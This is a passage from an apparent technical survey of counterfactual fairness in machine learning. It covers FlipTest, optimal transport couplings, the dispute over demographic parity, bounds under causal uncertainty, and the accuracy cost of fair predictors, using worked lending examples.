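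If there are as many women as men, the difference between these two numbers equals the difference between the numbers of women and men hired. The model therefore satisfies demographic parity exactly when the two numbers are equal. Even then, both can be large, which would suggest unfairness to particular kinds of women or men.

Black and colleagues illustrate FlipTest with synthetic data on work experience and hair length. A model trained to equalize hiring rates hired 27% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women. FlipTest found 1,215 women who were hired although their male counterparts were not, and 715 who were rejected although their male counterparts were hired. The 715 tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model was using long hair as a proxy for being a woman, which a comparison of hiring rates would not reveal.

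The figures also contain some error. With an exact map, the two numbers would differ by the gap in hires, about 300, but they differ by 500. Black and colleagues approximate the map with neural networks because the exact map between two samples varies greatly from sample to sample and does not cover new people. When they mapped a distribution to itself, which should leave everyone in place, the approximation still changed 315 decisions.

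They also compared the map with the causal model that Kusner and colleagues built for law students. The classifier predicted whether a student would finish the first year in the top half of the class. Replacing Black students with white twins from the causal model changed 811 predictions, and replacing them with counterparts from the map changed 835, always in the white student's favor. The students affected were not all the same, and those in the map's flipset tended to have higher grades and test scores.

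Black and colleagues treat a flip as a reason to investigate further, since an employer may have a good justification for the difference. They do not claim that a flip proves causation. They point out that American disparate impact law does not require proof that group membership caused the outcome, so a purely causal test could miss illegal discrimination.

### Couplings as counterfactual models

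De Lara and colleagues turn this idea into a general theory. Their transport-based counterfactual model specifies a coupling between the feature distributions of every two groups. A coupling may divide a person's weight among several counterparts. Reversing the coupling from group 0 to group 1 must give the coupling from group 1 to group 0. A predictor h is fair under the model if

h(a, x) = h(a′, x′)

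for every two people whom the coupling matches.

Any predictor that meets this condition also satisfies demographic parity, because the coupling matches all of one group with all of the other. How much more the condition requires depends on the coupling. If the coupling matches people at random, only a constant predictor is fair. But De Lara and colleagues prove that every classifier that satisfies demographic parity is fair under some coupling, such as one that matches approved people with approved people and rejected people with rejected people. A lender that approved the best half of group 1 and the worst half of group 0 could therefore claim to be counterfactually fair. De Lara and colleagues warn against such "fair-washing" and argue that practitioners must be able to justify their coupling.

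De Lara and colleagues recommend the coupling that minimizes the average squared distance between counterparts. It changes people as little as possible while reproducing the other group's distribution, and requires no causal graph or equations. Its counterparts resemble real members of the other group. In a dataset of body measurements, the map gave a man of 190 cm and 80 kg a female counterpart of 177 cm and 59 kg. An attribute flip would have kept his height and weight, which are unusual for a woman. A causal model can also produce unrealistic counterparts if its equations fit poorly. The linear model that De Lara and colleagues fitted to the law-school data gave some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0.

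### When the map gives the causal twins

With a single feature, the squared-distance map keeps each person's rank:

T(x) = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x)),

where F₀(x) is the share of group 0 with a score of at most x, and F₁⁻¹ converts that share back into a score in group 1. In the lending model, scores have variance 1 in both groups and a mean of 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. The applicant with A = 0 and X = 1 is at the 84th percentile of group 0. The 84th percentile of group 1 is 3, which is the score of the applicant's causal twin. In general T(x) = x + 2, so the map and the causal model agree about everyone.

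De Lara and colleagues prove that the map gives the causal twins whenever four conditions hold:

1. No recorded feature causes A, and A is independent of the features' background terms.
2. A person's record determines that person's background terms.
3. Within each group, the features have a continuous density and finite variance.
4. The function that takes each person to their twin is the gradient of a convex function.

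The proof is short. Under the first two conditions, replacing everyone in group 0 with their twins reproduces the distribution of group 1. By a classical theorem, only one gradient of a convex function can do this, and it is the optimal transport map for squared distance. With one feature, the fourth condition means that replacing two people with their twins never reverses the order of their scores. With several features, it holds in any linear model with additive background terms, because changing A then shifts everyone by the same amount.

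De Lara and colleagues train a predictor by adding the squared penalty discussed earlier, with weight λ, to the ordinary loss, but compute it between people matched by optimal transport instead of between causal counterfactuals. They prove that, for linear predictors with bounded coefficients, this objective approaches its best achievable value as the amount of data grows.

They tested the method on Adult (32,724 training records), COMPAS (4,120), the law-school data (13,109) and a dataset on crime rates in American communities (1,335), using ten random splits of each and values of λ from 0.0001 to 10. They counted a person as fairly treated if counterparts with at least 90% of the total weight received the same classification as that person or, in regression, a similar prediction. Raising λ increased the share of people treated fairly and generally narrowed the gap between groups, but made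 predictions less accurate. An earlier method that aims only at parity between groups usually reached the same parity with less loss of accuracy, but was less fair to matched individuals.

The law-school data provide a check on the theorem because a linear causal model is plausible there. Training with the map reduced the differences between causal twins almost exactly as much as those between matched students, and the predictions did not become constant. But the causal twins came from the fitted linear model, so this check cannot show that the model is right.

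Worst-case training can use these counterparts too. With two groups, an invertible map divides people into separate pairs, so the replacement argument for the twin loss still works, and some predictor that is fair under the map attains the smallest worst-case loss. With three or more groups and several features, the argument can fail because mapping someone from group 0 to group 1 and then to group 2 may give a different result from mapping them directly to group 2. People then no longer fall into separate families. Causal twins do not have this problem when records determine the background terms.

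### When group membership reverses people's order

Suppose X is a loan officer's rating and U measures how assertive an applicant is. Officers reward assertiveness in group 0 and penalize it in group 1, so that

X = U in group 0,  X = 2 − U in group 1.

This is the equation used earlier to show that different causal models can fit the same data. Since the data are the same, the optimal transport map is still x + 2, but the true twin of someone in group 0 with rating x now has a rating of 2 − x. Both formulas turn the distribution of group 0 into that of group 1, with an average squared change of 4 for the map and 8 for the true twins. Optimal transport minimizes this average, so it gives x + 2 whichever equation is true.

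Suppose the lender approves applicants when X − 2A is at least 0. This approves half of each group, and matched applicants always get the same decision, so FlipTest with an exact map would return an empty flipset. But an applicant in group 0 with a rating of 1 has a true twin in group 1 with a rating of 1, who is rejected because X − 2A is −1. In fact, every applicant has a true twin on the other side of the threshold and would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group, but the audit would not detect this.

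### Several features and sequential transport

With several features, the map can be wrong even if nobody's order is reversed. De Lara and colleagues give an example in which A changes how one feature affects another. A linear version has income I and credit score X, both in standardized units:

I = U_I,  X = A·I + U_X.

In one example, group membership does not affect income, but income raises the score only in group 1. Someone in group 0 with income 1 and score 0 has a causal counterfactual in group 1 with income 1 and score 1. The optimal transport map for squared distance matches this person to someone with income 0.89 and score 0.45. It lowers the person's income because small changes in both features give a smaller squared distance than a large change in one.

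The map could not have produced the true twin because it is the gradient of a convex function, so its Jacobian must be symmetric. An extra unit of income must therefore raise the counterpart's score by as much as an extra unit of score raises the counterpart's income. These two amounts are 1 and 0 for true twins, but both are 0.45 for the map.

Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid this problem by moving one feature at a time, in the order given by a known causal graph. For each feature, they find the person's rank among members of the same group who have the same values for the feature's causes. They give the person's counterpart the value at that rank among members of the other group whose causes have the values already computed for the counterpart.

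In the example, the method maps income first. Income has the same distribution in both groups, so it stays at 1. The person's score of 0 is the median for group 0 members with income 1, so it maps to 1, the median for group 1 members with income 1. The result is the true twin, which the method does not find if the variables are in the wrong order.

| Method | Counterpart's income | Counterpart's score |
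|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 1 | 1 |
| Squared-distance map | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Sequential transport, income first | 1 | 1 |
| Sequential transport, score first | 0.71 | 0 |

Each step involves only one variable, so the method has an explicit formula that the lender can apply to new applicants without solving the transport problem again. Fernandes Machado and colleagues connect it to causal models in which every feature rises with its own independent background term. In these models, keeping a person's rank at each step also keeps their background term, so the method needs the causal graph but not the equations. It still gives the wrong twin for the loan officer's ratings, because the rating falls as U rises in group 1.

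### Hidden causes and selective records

The theorem's first condition can also fail. In the earlier example, half a point of the two-point gap in credit scores came from an unrecorded common cause of A and X. The map still adds two points, because it reproduces the whole gap between the groups, whatever caused it.

Selection into the data causes a similar error. Suppose the lending model is correct, but an online form turned away every group 0 applicant with a score below 0, and the lender has no record of them. The applicant with a score of 1 is then at the 68th percentile of the recorded members of group 0, not the 84th. The map therefore undervalues the group 0 applicants who passed the screening. It gives this one a counterpart with a score of 2.48, while the true twin scores 3, so a predictor that is fair under the map treats this applicant, who has U = 1, like a member of group 1 with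 U = 0.48.

De Lara and colleagues think the first condition almost always holds in fairness problems, since race and sex usually have no recorded causes. This seems too optimistic. Nothing causes A in the screening example either, yet A and U are dependent in the lender's records because the form treated the groups differently.

### Regression with transport at each level of ability

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) apply transport to predictions instead of features, separately at each level of a background variable V, such as a student's ability. A student's features depend on V, group membership and random noise. V is independent of group membership, and they assume that the modeler can compute V from the student's record. They construct a counterfactual by keeping V, changing the group and drawing new noise.

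Under these assumptions, they prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity at each level of V, meaning that among people with the same V, its predictions have the same distribution in every group.

They also derive the fair predictor with the smallest squared error. It takes the most accurate prediction for a person and finds its rank among people in the same group with the same V. It then averages the predictions at that rank in each group, again among people with the same V, weighting each group by its size. In the lending model with V = U and groups of equal size, this gives U + 1, as before.

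A synthetic experiment shows why the level of V matters. V is uniform between 0 and 1, the noise e is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and the feature is V + e in group 1 and −V + e in group 0. The outcome almost equals the feature. High values in group 1 therefore correspond to low values in group 0, as with the loan officer's ratings. Generali Lince and colleagues compared three fair predictors, whose formulas we can work out by hand. Error and unfairness are relative to the original model, and unfairness measures how far apart the groups' predictions are at the same V.

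| Predictor | Prediction in group 1 | Prediction in group 0 | Error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses V alone | 0 | 0 | 110.7 | 0 |
| Parity overall | V + e − 0.5 | −V + e + 0.5 | 85.3 | 0.25 |
| Parity at each level of V | e | e | 101.0 | 0 |

The errors look very large because the original model is nearly perfect. Overall parity gives the smallest error, but among people with V = 1, predictions still average one point higher in group 1 than in group 0, and among people with V near 0 the difference is reversed. Parity at each level of V removes both differences and is more accurate than using V alone because it keeps the noise, which affects the outcome.

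Few people share exactly the same V, so Generali Lince and colleagues divide its range into intervals. Wide intervals mix people of different ability, while narrow ones contain too few people to estimate ranks well. Let n be the number of records used for the correction. With the best width, both the unfairness and the extra error from estimation shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving them takes roughly eight times as much data. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate in every case that meets their assumptions.

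On the law-school data, they first inferred V with a causal model like that of Kusner and colleagues. Their method removed 99% of the original model's unfairness and raised its error by 5.4%. Overall parity raised the error by 5.2% but removed only 91% of the unfairness. When they inferred V with a neural network instead, their method removed only 80% of the unfairness, and overall parity increased it to 16.6 times its original level. The results thus depend heavily on how the modeler infers V.

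Drawing new noise also makes the requirement weaker than requiring equal predictions for a person and their twin. Suppose stress lowers marks in one group and raises them in the other. If the model treats stress as noise, predictions can have the same distribution in both groups even though each student's prediction would have been different had they belonged to the other group.

### Changing the past instead of the attribute

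The half-point from a common cause counts as an error only if the lender imagines changing A but nothing before it. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps every causal equation and changes the earlier conditions that led to A. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) illustrates the difference with two production lines that stop on a common signal. The question is whether the second line would have kept running if the first had. If someone had overridden the first line's controls, the second would still have stopped. In the backtracking counterfactual, the signal was never sent, so both lines would have kept running.

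The usual and backtracking counterfactuals for a protected attribute can give different twins. Suppose an applicant's group A always equals their parents' group M, and the credit score is X = M + A + U. An applicant with M = A = 0 and X = 1 has U = 1. The usual counterfactual changes only A, which gives a twin with a score of 2. Backtracking also changes M, which gives a score of 3. The average scores of the two groups differ by 2, so the squared-distance map also gives 3, which matches the backtracking twin but not the usual one.

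FlipTest matches members of observed groups, whereas Liu and colleagues move a person's background terms and assume that the causal model is known. The person's record may be consistent with many values of these terms, so they work with a distribution over them. Among the distributions that would produce the desired change, they choose the one closest to the original in 2-Wasserstein distance. They prove that one solution is to move each possible set of values to the nearest values that produce the change.

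This solution can make background terms depend on each other even if the causal model treats them as independent. A second version of the method requires them to be independent, but it is harder to compute and can give a different answer. In one example, the first version gave two outcomes with equal probability, while the second gave only one.

In experiments on synthetic causal models, Liu and colleagues also checked whether the unchanged causal equations could have produced the outcomes of ordinary interventions. They always could in a model with five variables, could in 88% of cases in a model with six, and never could in a model with ten. An ordinary counterfactual twin may therefore be someone who could not exist under the original equations.

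## Counterfactual fairness when the causal model is uncertain

A transport map gives each applicant a counterpart that matches the true twin under some causal models but not others, and the lender cannot tell from the data which model is true. One response is to let the adversary choose any causal model the lender cannot rule out. The lender's predictions must then be fair, or nearly fair, under all of these models.

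### Why experiments cannot identify the twins

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: patterns in data, the results of interventions, and what would have happened to the same person under other conditions. Counterfactual fairness belongs to the third level, and answers at the first two generally do not determine whether a predictor is counterfactually fair.

Suppose 50% of applicants in group 0 and 70% in group 1 own a home, and nothing causes both group membership and home ownership. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would give us only these two percentages, because we would observe each person in just one group. Many mixtures of four types of people could produce these percentages: those who would own a home in either group, in neither group, only in group 0, or only in group 1.

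| Type | Owns in group 0 | Owns in group 1 | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always owns | Yes | Yes | 0.5 − h |
| Owns only in group 1 | No | Yes | 0.2 + h |
| Owns only in group 0 | Yes | No | h |
| Never owns | No | No | 0.3 − h |

Any h from 0 to 0.3 fits the data and the experiment equally well. The share of people whose home ownership depends on their group is 0.2 + 2h, so it could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

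*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives a similar example with a continuous feature. In the lending model, let the score be U₀ in group 0 and 2 + U₁ in group 1, where U₀ and U₁ are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The original model assumes ρ = 1, and the loan officer who rewards assertiveness in one group and penalizes it in the other corresponds to ρ = −1. Changing ρ does not change the distribution of scores within either group. The table shows the twin of the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1, and the effect of a rule that approves everyone with X − 2A ≥ 0.

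| Correlation ρ | Twin's average score | Standard deviation of twin's score | Share of people whose twin gets the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.44 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 33% |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Kusner and colleagues accept this limit and describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures.

### The dispute over demographic parity

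The rule in the table approves half of each group whatever ρ is, so it always satisfies demographic parity, but it is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) nevertheless argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are basically equivalent.

Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background terms are independent of the protected attribute. A counterfactually fair predictor gives the members of group 0 the same predictions they would have received in group 1. If the background terms have the same distribution in both groups, those predictions have the same distribution as the ones group 1 actually receives. Under this assumption, a parity gap shows that a predictor is not counterfactually fair.

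This test can fail without independence. In the earlier screening example, an online form turned away every group 0 applicant with a score below 0. Approving everyone with U of at least 0 is counterfactually fair, but it approves all remaining applicants in group 0 and only half of those in group 1. Silva adds that parity can also fail when a predictor uses something that precedes the protected attribute, or when the lender adopts a path-specific version of fairness.

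For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and treat its prediction u as the person's background variable. The new predictor outputs u, which does not change when A changes, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that this uses a "trivial causal model," but we can make the model fit the data by first drawing u and then drawing the person's features from those of people in the same group who receive the prediction u. De Lara and colleagues make the same point with their theorem that every classifier satisfying parity is fair under some coupling, and their warning about fair-washing applies here too.

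Silva, a coauthor of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, replies that for any predictor satisfying parity, an adversary can choose a causal model that fits the data but under which the predictor is unfair. This is true of every predictor that is not constant. The adversary can assume that the features a person would have had in the other group are a random draw from that group. If a rule approves a share q of each group, the person and their counterfactual twin in the other group then get different decisions with probability 2q(1 − q). The adversary can make decisions differ more often by pairing approved people with rejected ones.

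The two arguments are compatible because Rosenblatt and Witter let the designer choose the causal model after seeing the predictor, whereas Silva lets an adversary choose it. Silva's argument is the right one for a lender who wants to treat applicants the same as their counterfactual twins under the true causal model, because that lender cannot rely on a model chosen to make the predictor look fair.

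Parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong enough causal assumptions, as Silva shows for a linear example. In the original lending model, a linear predictor's outputs for any person and their twin differ by tA + 2tX. The two groups' average predictions differ by the same amount, so parity makes both differences zero. This result depends on the additive equation and the linear predictor. For example, a predictor that outputs U in group 0 and −U in group 1 satisfies parity, but its predictions for twins differ by 2|U|.

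Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods for predicting law students' first-year grades. Two simple methods adjust ordinary predictions. One standardizes the predictions within each group and rescales them to the whole population. The other finds each student's percentile within their group and assigns the prediction at that percentile in the whole population. The table gives each method's root mean squared error and the p-value from a test of whether four groups, defined by race and sex, have similar typical predictions, where a small p-value is evidence against parity.

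| Method | Error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | .881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Level 1, as implemented | .933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 | .936 | .951 |
| Level 3 | .908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Standardizing within groups | .919 | .983 |
| Matching ranks | .921 | .998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the simple methods outperform all three levels in fairness, accuracy and efficiency, but on these data Level 3 had a lower error than either simple method. Their version of Level 1 removed only race and sex from the inputs. Silva objects that this is nearly the opposite of the original Level 1, which uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect. The p-values measure parity, so they cannot show which method gives students the same predictions as their true counterfactual twins.

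Both simple methods keep the order of students within each group, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider more transparent. Keeping this order gives twins the same prediction only if changing groups would never reverse the order of two students' predictions. The transport map relies on the same assumption for a single feature.

### How the source of bias determines the matching group measure

Anthis and Veitch connect counterfactual fairness to different group fairness measures, depending on how the protected attribute A became associated with the outcome in the data. They consider predictors based on features that A does not affect. They also prove that counterfactually fair predictors can be the most accurate ones in an unbiased population.

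In their example of measurement error, race affects whether the police and courts record a crime but not whether someone commits it. Selection on the label occurs when both the outcome and A affect who enters the data, as when sick people and wealthier people are more likely to have laboratory tests. Selection on predictors occurs when A and the features affect who enters the data, as when a bank's customers differ from the wider population in both group membership and finances. They prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity under measurement error, equalized odds under selection on the label, and calibration under selection on predictors.

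We can check this with a feature V that A does not affect. Suppose half of each group will repay, and 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have V. The lender approves everyone who has V. This rule is counterfactually fair. Each cell below gives the percentage for group 0, then group 1, using the outcomes in the lender's records.

| Problem in the data | Approved | Approved among repayers | Approved among defaulters | Repaid among approved |
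|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of group 0's repayments are recorded as defaults | 50, 50 | 80, 80 | 40, 20 | 40, 80 |
| Half of group 0's defaulters are missing | 60, 50 | 80, 80 | 20, 20 | 89, 80 |
| Half of group 0's applicants without V are missing | 67, 50 | 89, 80 | 33, 20 | 80, 80 |

The rule is the same in every row, but it satisfies only parity in the first, only equalized odds in the second, and only calibration in the third. For a yes-or-no decision, calibration also requires equal repayment rates among rejected applicants. In the last row, that rate is 20% in both groups.

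Anthis and Veitch tested the theorem on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute that changed the race entry of most people in one group. They introduced each kind of bias and trained a counterfactually fair predictor. The table shows the percentage-point difference between groups on each measure.

| Bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.05 | 9.06 | −81.58 |
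| Selection on label | 13.21 | −0.21 | 22.25 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.28 | 7.89 | 0.40 |

In each row, the measure that the theorem identifies is close to zero, and the others are much larger. The experiment confirms the theorem in data built to fit its assumptions, but it cannot show how often real data fit those assumptions.

One assumption is that the association between A and the outcome is "purely spurious," meaning that once we know A and the features it does not affect, the remaining features provide no further information about the outcome. The lending model violates this assumption because its only feature, the credit score, depends on A and still predicts repayment within each group. Anthis and Veitch also assume that nothing in the model causes A.

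A third assumption, faithfulness, is that causal effects never cancel exactly. It rules out Silva's counterexamples, in which A affects the features but the predictor makes the distribution of predictions independent of A. The assumption may be reasonable for a predictor trained only for accuracy. But Anthis and Veitch suggest enforcing the matching group measure to achieve counterfactual fairness, and a model trained to satisfy parity may do so through this kind of cancellation.

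### Bounds from a causal graph

A lender who knows the causal graph but not the equations can compute a range for each twin's prediction. *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) shows when a range is necessary. Assuming no hidden factor affects more than one variable, the data fail to determine the counterfactual if and only if the description of the person includes a feature that A affects and that in turn affects the prediction.

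Suppose the lender approves 90% of home owners and 30% of other applicants in both groups. An applicant's twin might or might not own a home, so Wu, Zhang and Wu bound the twin's chance of approval by the lowest and highest possible values, 30% and 90%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, obtain tighter bounds by dividing people into types, like the four types of home owner above. For categorical data, the number of types is finite even if the background terms can take infinitely many values. The observed frequencies place linear constraints on the shares of the types, and a linear program finds the smallest and largest counterfactual probabilities that are consistent with them. In the example, between 40% and 100% of group 0's owners would own a home if they were in group 1, and the same bounds apply to its non-owners.

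| Applicant in group 0 | Chance of approval | Twin's chance, simple bounds | Twin's chance, tightest bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 90% | 30% to 90% | 54% to 90% |
| Does not own a home | 30% | 30% to 90% | 54% to 90% |

The tighter bounds prove that the rule is unfair to applicants in group 0 who do not own a home. In every model that fits, their chance of approval would be at least 24 percentage points higher in group 1. Under the simple bounds, their chance might not change at all. The method of Wu and colleagues also allows hidden common causes, but these can widen the range. If an unrecorded variable affects both group membership and home ownership, group 1's ownership rate does not restrict how many members of group 0 would have owned homes had they been in group 1, and the tightest bounds return to 30% and 90%.

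Wu, Zhang and Wu use their bounds to repair a classifier. They replace its decisions with ones that match those recorded in the data as often as possible, while keeping the largest possible difference between a person and their twin below a tolerance τ. In the example, every approval rate in group 0 would have to be within τ of every rate in group 1. If τ were 5 percentage points, the rates for owners and non-owners in the same group could differ by at most 10 points, so the lender could make little use of home ownership.

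A weak causal assumption can narrow the range considerably. If belonging to group 1 never prevents anyone from owning a home, then h = 0. A group 0 applicant's twin then has exactly a 90% chance of approval if the applicant owns a home, and exactly 54% if the applicant does not.

Silva uses such an assumption to answer an objection about a law school applicant with a severe disability. Critics argued that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this applicant as an average applicant without the disability, even though reaching the same score was much harder. Silva assumes that nobody would score lower without the disability, and that the prediction rises with a person's scores both with and without it. If two applicants have the same actual score but only one has the disability, that applicant would score at least as high without it, and the other would score no higher with it. The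 applicant with the disability therefore gets at least as high a prediction as the other, whatever the exact equations are.

### Approximate fairness in several models

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, consider experts who disagree about the causal model. Requiring exact fairness under each expert's model usually leaves very few predictors. Suppose one expert thinks that group membership adds 2 points to the credit score, and another thinks it adds 1.5 and attributes the other half point of the gap to a hidden common cause. A linear predictor with weight tA on group membership and tX on the credit score is fair under both models only if tA + 2tX = 0 and tA + 1.5tX = 0. Both weights must then be zero, so the predictor is constant. The lender could still use any feature that group membership does not affect in either model.

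Russell and colleagues therefore allow twins' predictions to differ by up to ε. If a model gives each person a distribution of twins, the difference may exceed ε with probability at most δ. They train a predictor by minimizing

ordinary loss + λ × sum over models of the average of max(0, |difference between twins' predictions| − ε),

and they choose the smallest λ that keeps 95% of people within the tolerance in every model. The causal models are needed only during training.

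In the lending example, with squared error and the requirement applied to everyone, the best linear predictors are as follows.

| Tolerance ε | Best linear predictor | Difference if A adds 1.5 | Difference if A adds 2 | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.4X − 0.7A + 0.95 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 2.26 |
| 0.25 | X − 1.75A + 0.875 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.77 |

The lender could instead give each model a probability and take the weighted average of the predictors that are fair under each. Russell and colleagues argue against this because the average may be very unfair under one of the models, and a regulator may require a limit on the worst case. If the lender gives the 1.5-point model a probability of 90%, the weighted average of X − 1.5A and X − 2A is X − 1.55A. Twins' predictions then differ by 0.45 if the 2-point model is true.

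Russell and colleagues tested their method on law-school and COMPAS data, using two causal models for each dataset. On COMPAS, both linear and neural-network classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction even when δ was small, and their accuracy approached that of an unconstrained classifier as ε grew. The method protects people only if the true model is close to one on the list. For example, if group membership actually adds 1 point, the last predictor in the table gives twins predictions that differ by 0.75.

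### Sensitivity to hidden common causes

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, replace the list with a continuous range of models. They train a fair predictor assuming that the features' error terms are independent. They then suppose that the error terms are correlated, refit the causal equations, and compute new twins. They measure unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for people and for these twins. An adversary chooses the correlations, none of which may exceed a limit p.

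On the law-school data, where the error terms belong to earlier grades and entrance exam scores, unfairness rose quickly for small p, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misspecification of the model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second. The pattern was similar on data from a survey of British health service staff, with three correlated error terms.

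In both datasets, predictors trained without a fairness requirement had higher unfairness scores at every p. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, for those predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far predictions were from the fair predictor's rather than how much they differed between twins.

Hidden causes that correlate the features' error terms may also be among the less harmful kinds. If the equations are linear and nothing hidden affects group membership, the total effect of group membership on each feature equals the difference between the groups' averages. The strength of the correlation then doesn't change the counterfactual twins, so the unfairness in these experiments probably came from nonlinear terms or estimation error.

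A hidden cause of both group membership and a feature is more harmful. As in the earlier example, the predictor X − 2A then gives twins predictions that differ by the part of the credit-score gap due to the hidden cause. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest reversing the analysis, which also works here. A lender who can tolerate a difference of 0.3 can ask experts whether hidden causes could plausibly account for more than 0.3 points of the gap.

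### Uncertainty about the graph

Sometimes nobody knows which variables cause which. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs without cycles, too many for experts to consider one by one. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm that resamples the training data many times and finds the graphs that best fit each sample and an auditor's restrictions. They fit linear equations to each graph and use them to compute each person's counterfactual twin. They then report how often a classifier's decision changes, with an interval covering the results from 95% of the graphs.

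They first generated 1,000 records with a random protected attribute and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows how often a logistic regression's negative predictions became positive when the attribute changed from 0 to 1.

| Auditor's restriction | Average share that changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| The features cannot cause the attribute | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
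| The attribute does not directly affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| The attribute does not directly affect X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

The restriction in the second row is true because Valério and colleagues drew the attribute at random, and the result shows considerable unfairness. The third row has a similarly narrow interval but leads to the opposite conclusion. An auditor who starts from a false restriction can therefore be wrongly confident that an unfair classifier is fair.

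On COMPAS, Valério and colleagues assumed that race, age and sex do not affect each other and that no other feature affects them. Among white defendants whom the classifiers predicted would not reoffend, between 27% and 42% would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black, depending on the classifier. No interval was wider than five percentage points. Adding these assumptions made the proposed graphs differ more on the effects of race but less on the share of decisions that would change. Linearity may explain this, because graphs that fit the data and place race first must imply roughly the same total effect of race on each feature.

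These intervals cover only uncertainty about the graph. They assume linear equations and no hidden common causes, and they do not cover uncertainty about the correlation ρ between a person's background terms in the two groups. In the lending model, an auditor who knows that A affects X has no uncertainty about the graph. For the rule that approves everyone with X − 2A ≥ 0, the auditor using this method would estimate that almost no decisions change, even if ρ were −1 and every applicant's twin received the opposite decision.

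## The cost in accuracy

When the lender replaces the predictor X with the fair predictor U + 1, the squared error rises from 1 to 2. Fairness and robustness requirements can lower accuracy in three ways. A fair predictor gives up information about the outcome that comes through the protected attribute. A robust predictor guards against shifts that may never happen. And a lender with a wrong metric or causal model may discard information that it could have used fairly. A single accuracy figure combines these losses, so the four points of balanced accuracy that SenSR lost on the Adult data could include all three.

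### The information a fair predictor gives up

In the lending model, repayment is Y = 2A + U + e. No predictor can anticipate e, which has a variance of 1. A fair predictor can't respond to 2A either, so its squared error is at least

Var(e) + Var(2A) = 1 + 4 × 1/4 = 2.

The loss rises by 1, which is the variance of 2A. Predicting 1 for everyone has a loss of 3, so the fair predictor improves on that by half as much as X does.

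*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* proves a general version of this result. It assumes that a person's record determines the background terms U and that U is independent of A. Let m₀(u) and m₁(u) be the expected outcomes in groups 0 and 1 for people with U = u, and let p be the share of people in group 1. A fair predictor must give all these people the same prediction c, which adds

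(1 − p)(m₀ − c)² + p(m₁ − c)²

to the squared error. The best c is the weighted average of m₀ and m₁. Substituting it and averaging over U gives

least extra loss = p(1 − p) × E[(m₁(U) − m₀(U))²].

For the lender, m₁ − m₀ is always 2, so the extra loss is 1 with equal groups and 0.36 when 90% of applicants are in group 1. For the car insurer, the extra loss is zero because race does not affect accidents. The insurer loses accuracy only if it leaves race out. With the numbers used earlier, leaving race out gives a squared error of 0.5, while the fair predictor makes no errors.

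Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a classifier gives to the actual outcome. For classifiers trained with it, the smallest increase in loss from requiring fairness is the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which measures how much A reveals about Y once U is known. Suppose that among applicants with the same U, 60% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 repay, and the groups are equally large. Predicting these two rates gives a loss of 0.587, and predicting 70% for everyone gives 0.611. But a lender that approves every applicant whose predicted probability of repaying is above one half makes the same decisions either way, and is right 70% of the time. A fairness requirement can therefore make the predicted probabilities less accurate without changing the percentage of correct decisions.

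Generali Lince and colleagues prove a related bound for counterfactuals that redraw a person's noise when the group changes. The best fair predictor's extra squared error is at most the unfairness of the most accurate predictor. To measure unfairness, they take people with the same V and compare each group's distribution of predictions with the common distribution closest to all of the groups' distributions in average squared 2-Wasserstein distance. For the lender, with V = U, the extra squared error and the unfairness are both 1.

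A lender can also accept partial fairness by giving weight w to the best fair predictor and 1 − w to the most accurate one. This shrinks the difference between twins by the fraction w, but loses only w² as much accuracy as full fairness would. Halving the difference therefore loses a quarter as much accuracy as eliminating it, and each further reduction of the same size loses more than the one before.

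### How the radius affects accuracy

Suppose the lender also guards against changes in U, using a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius δ in which moving between twins is free. Causally fair DRO then selects a fair predictor of the form 1 + tU. Its ordinary loss is 2 + (1 − t)², and its worst-case loss is

(√(2 + (1 − t)²) + δt)².

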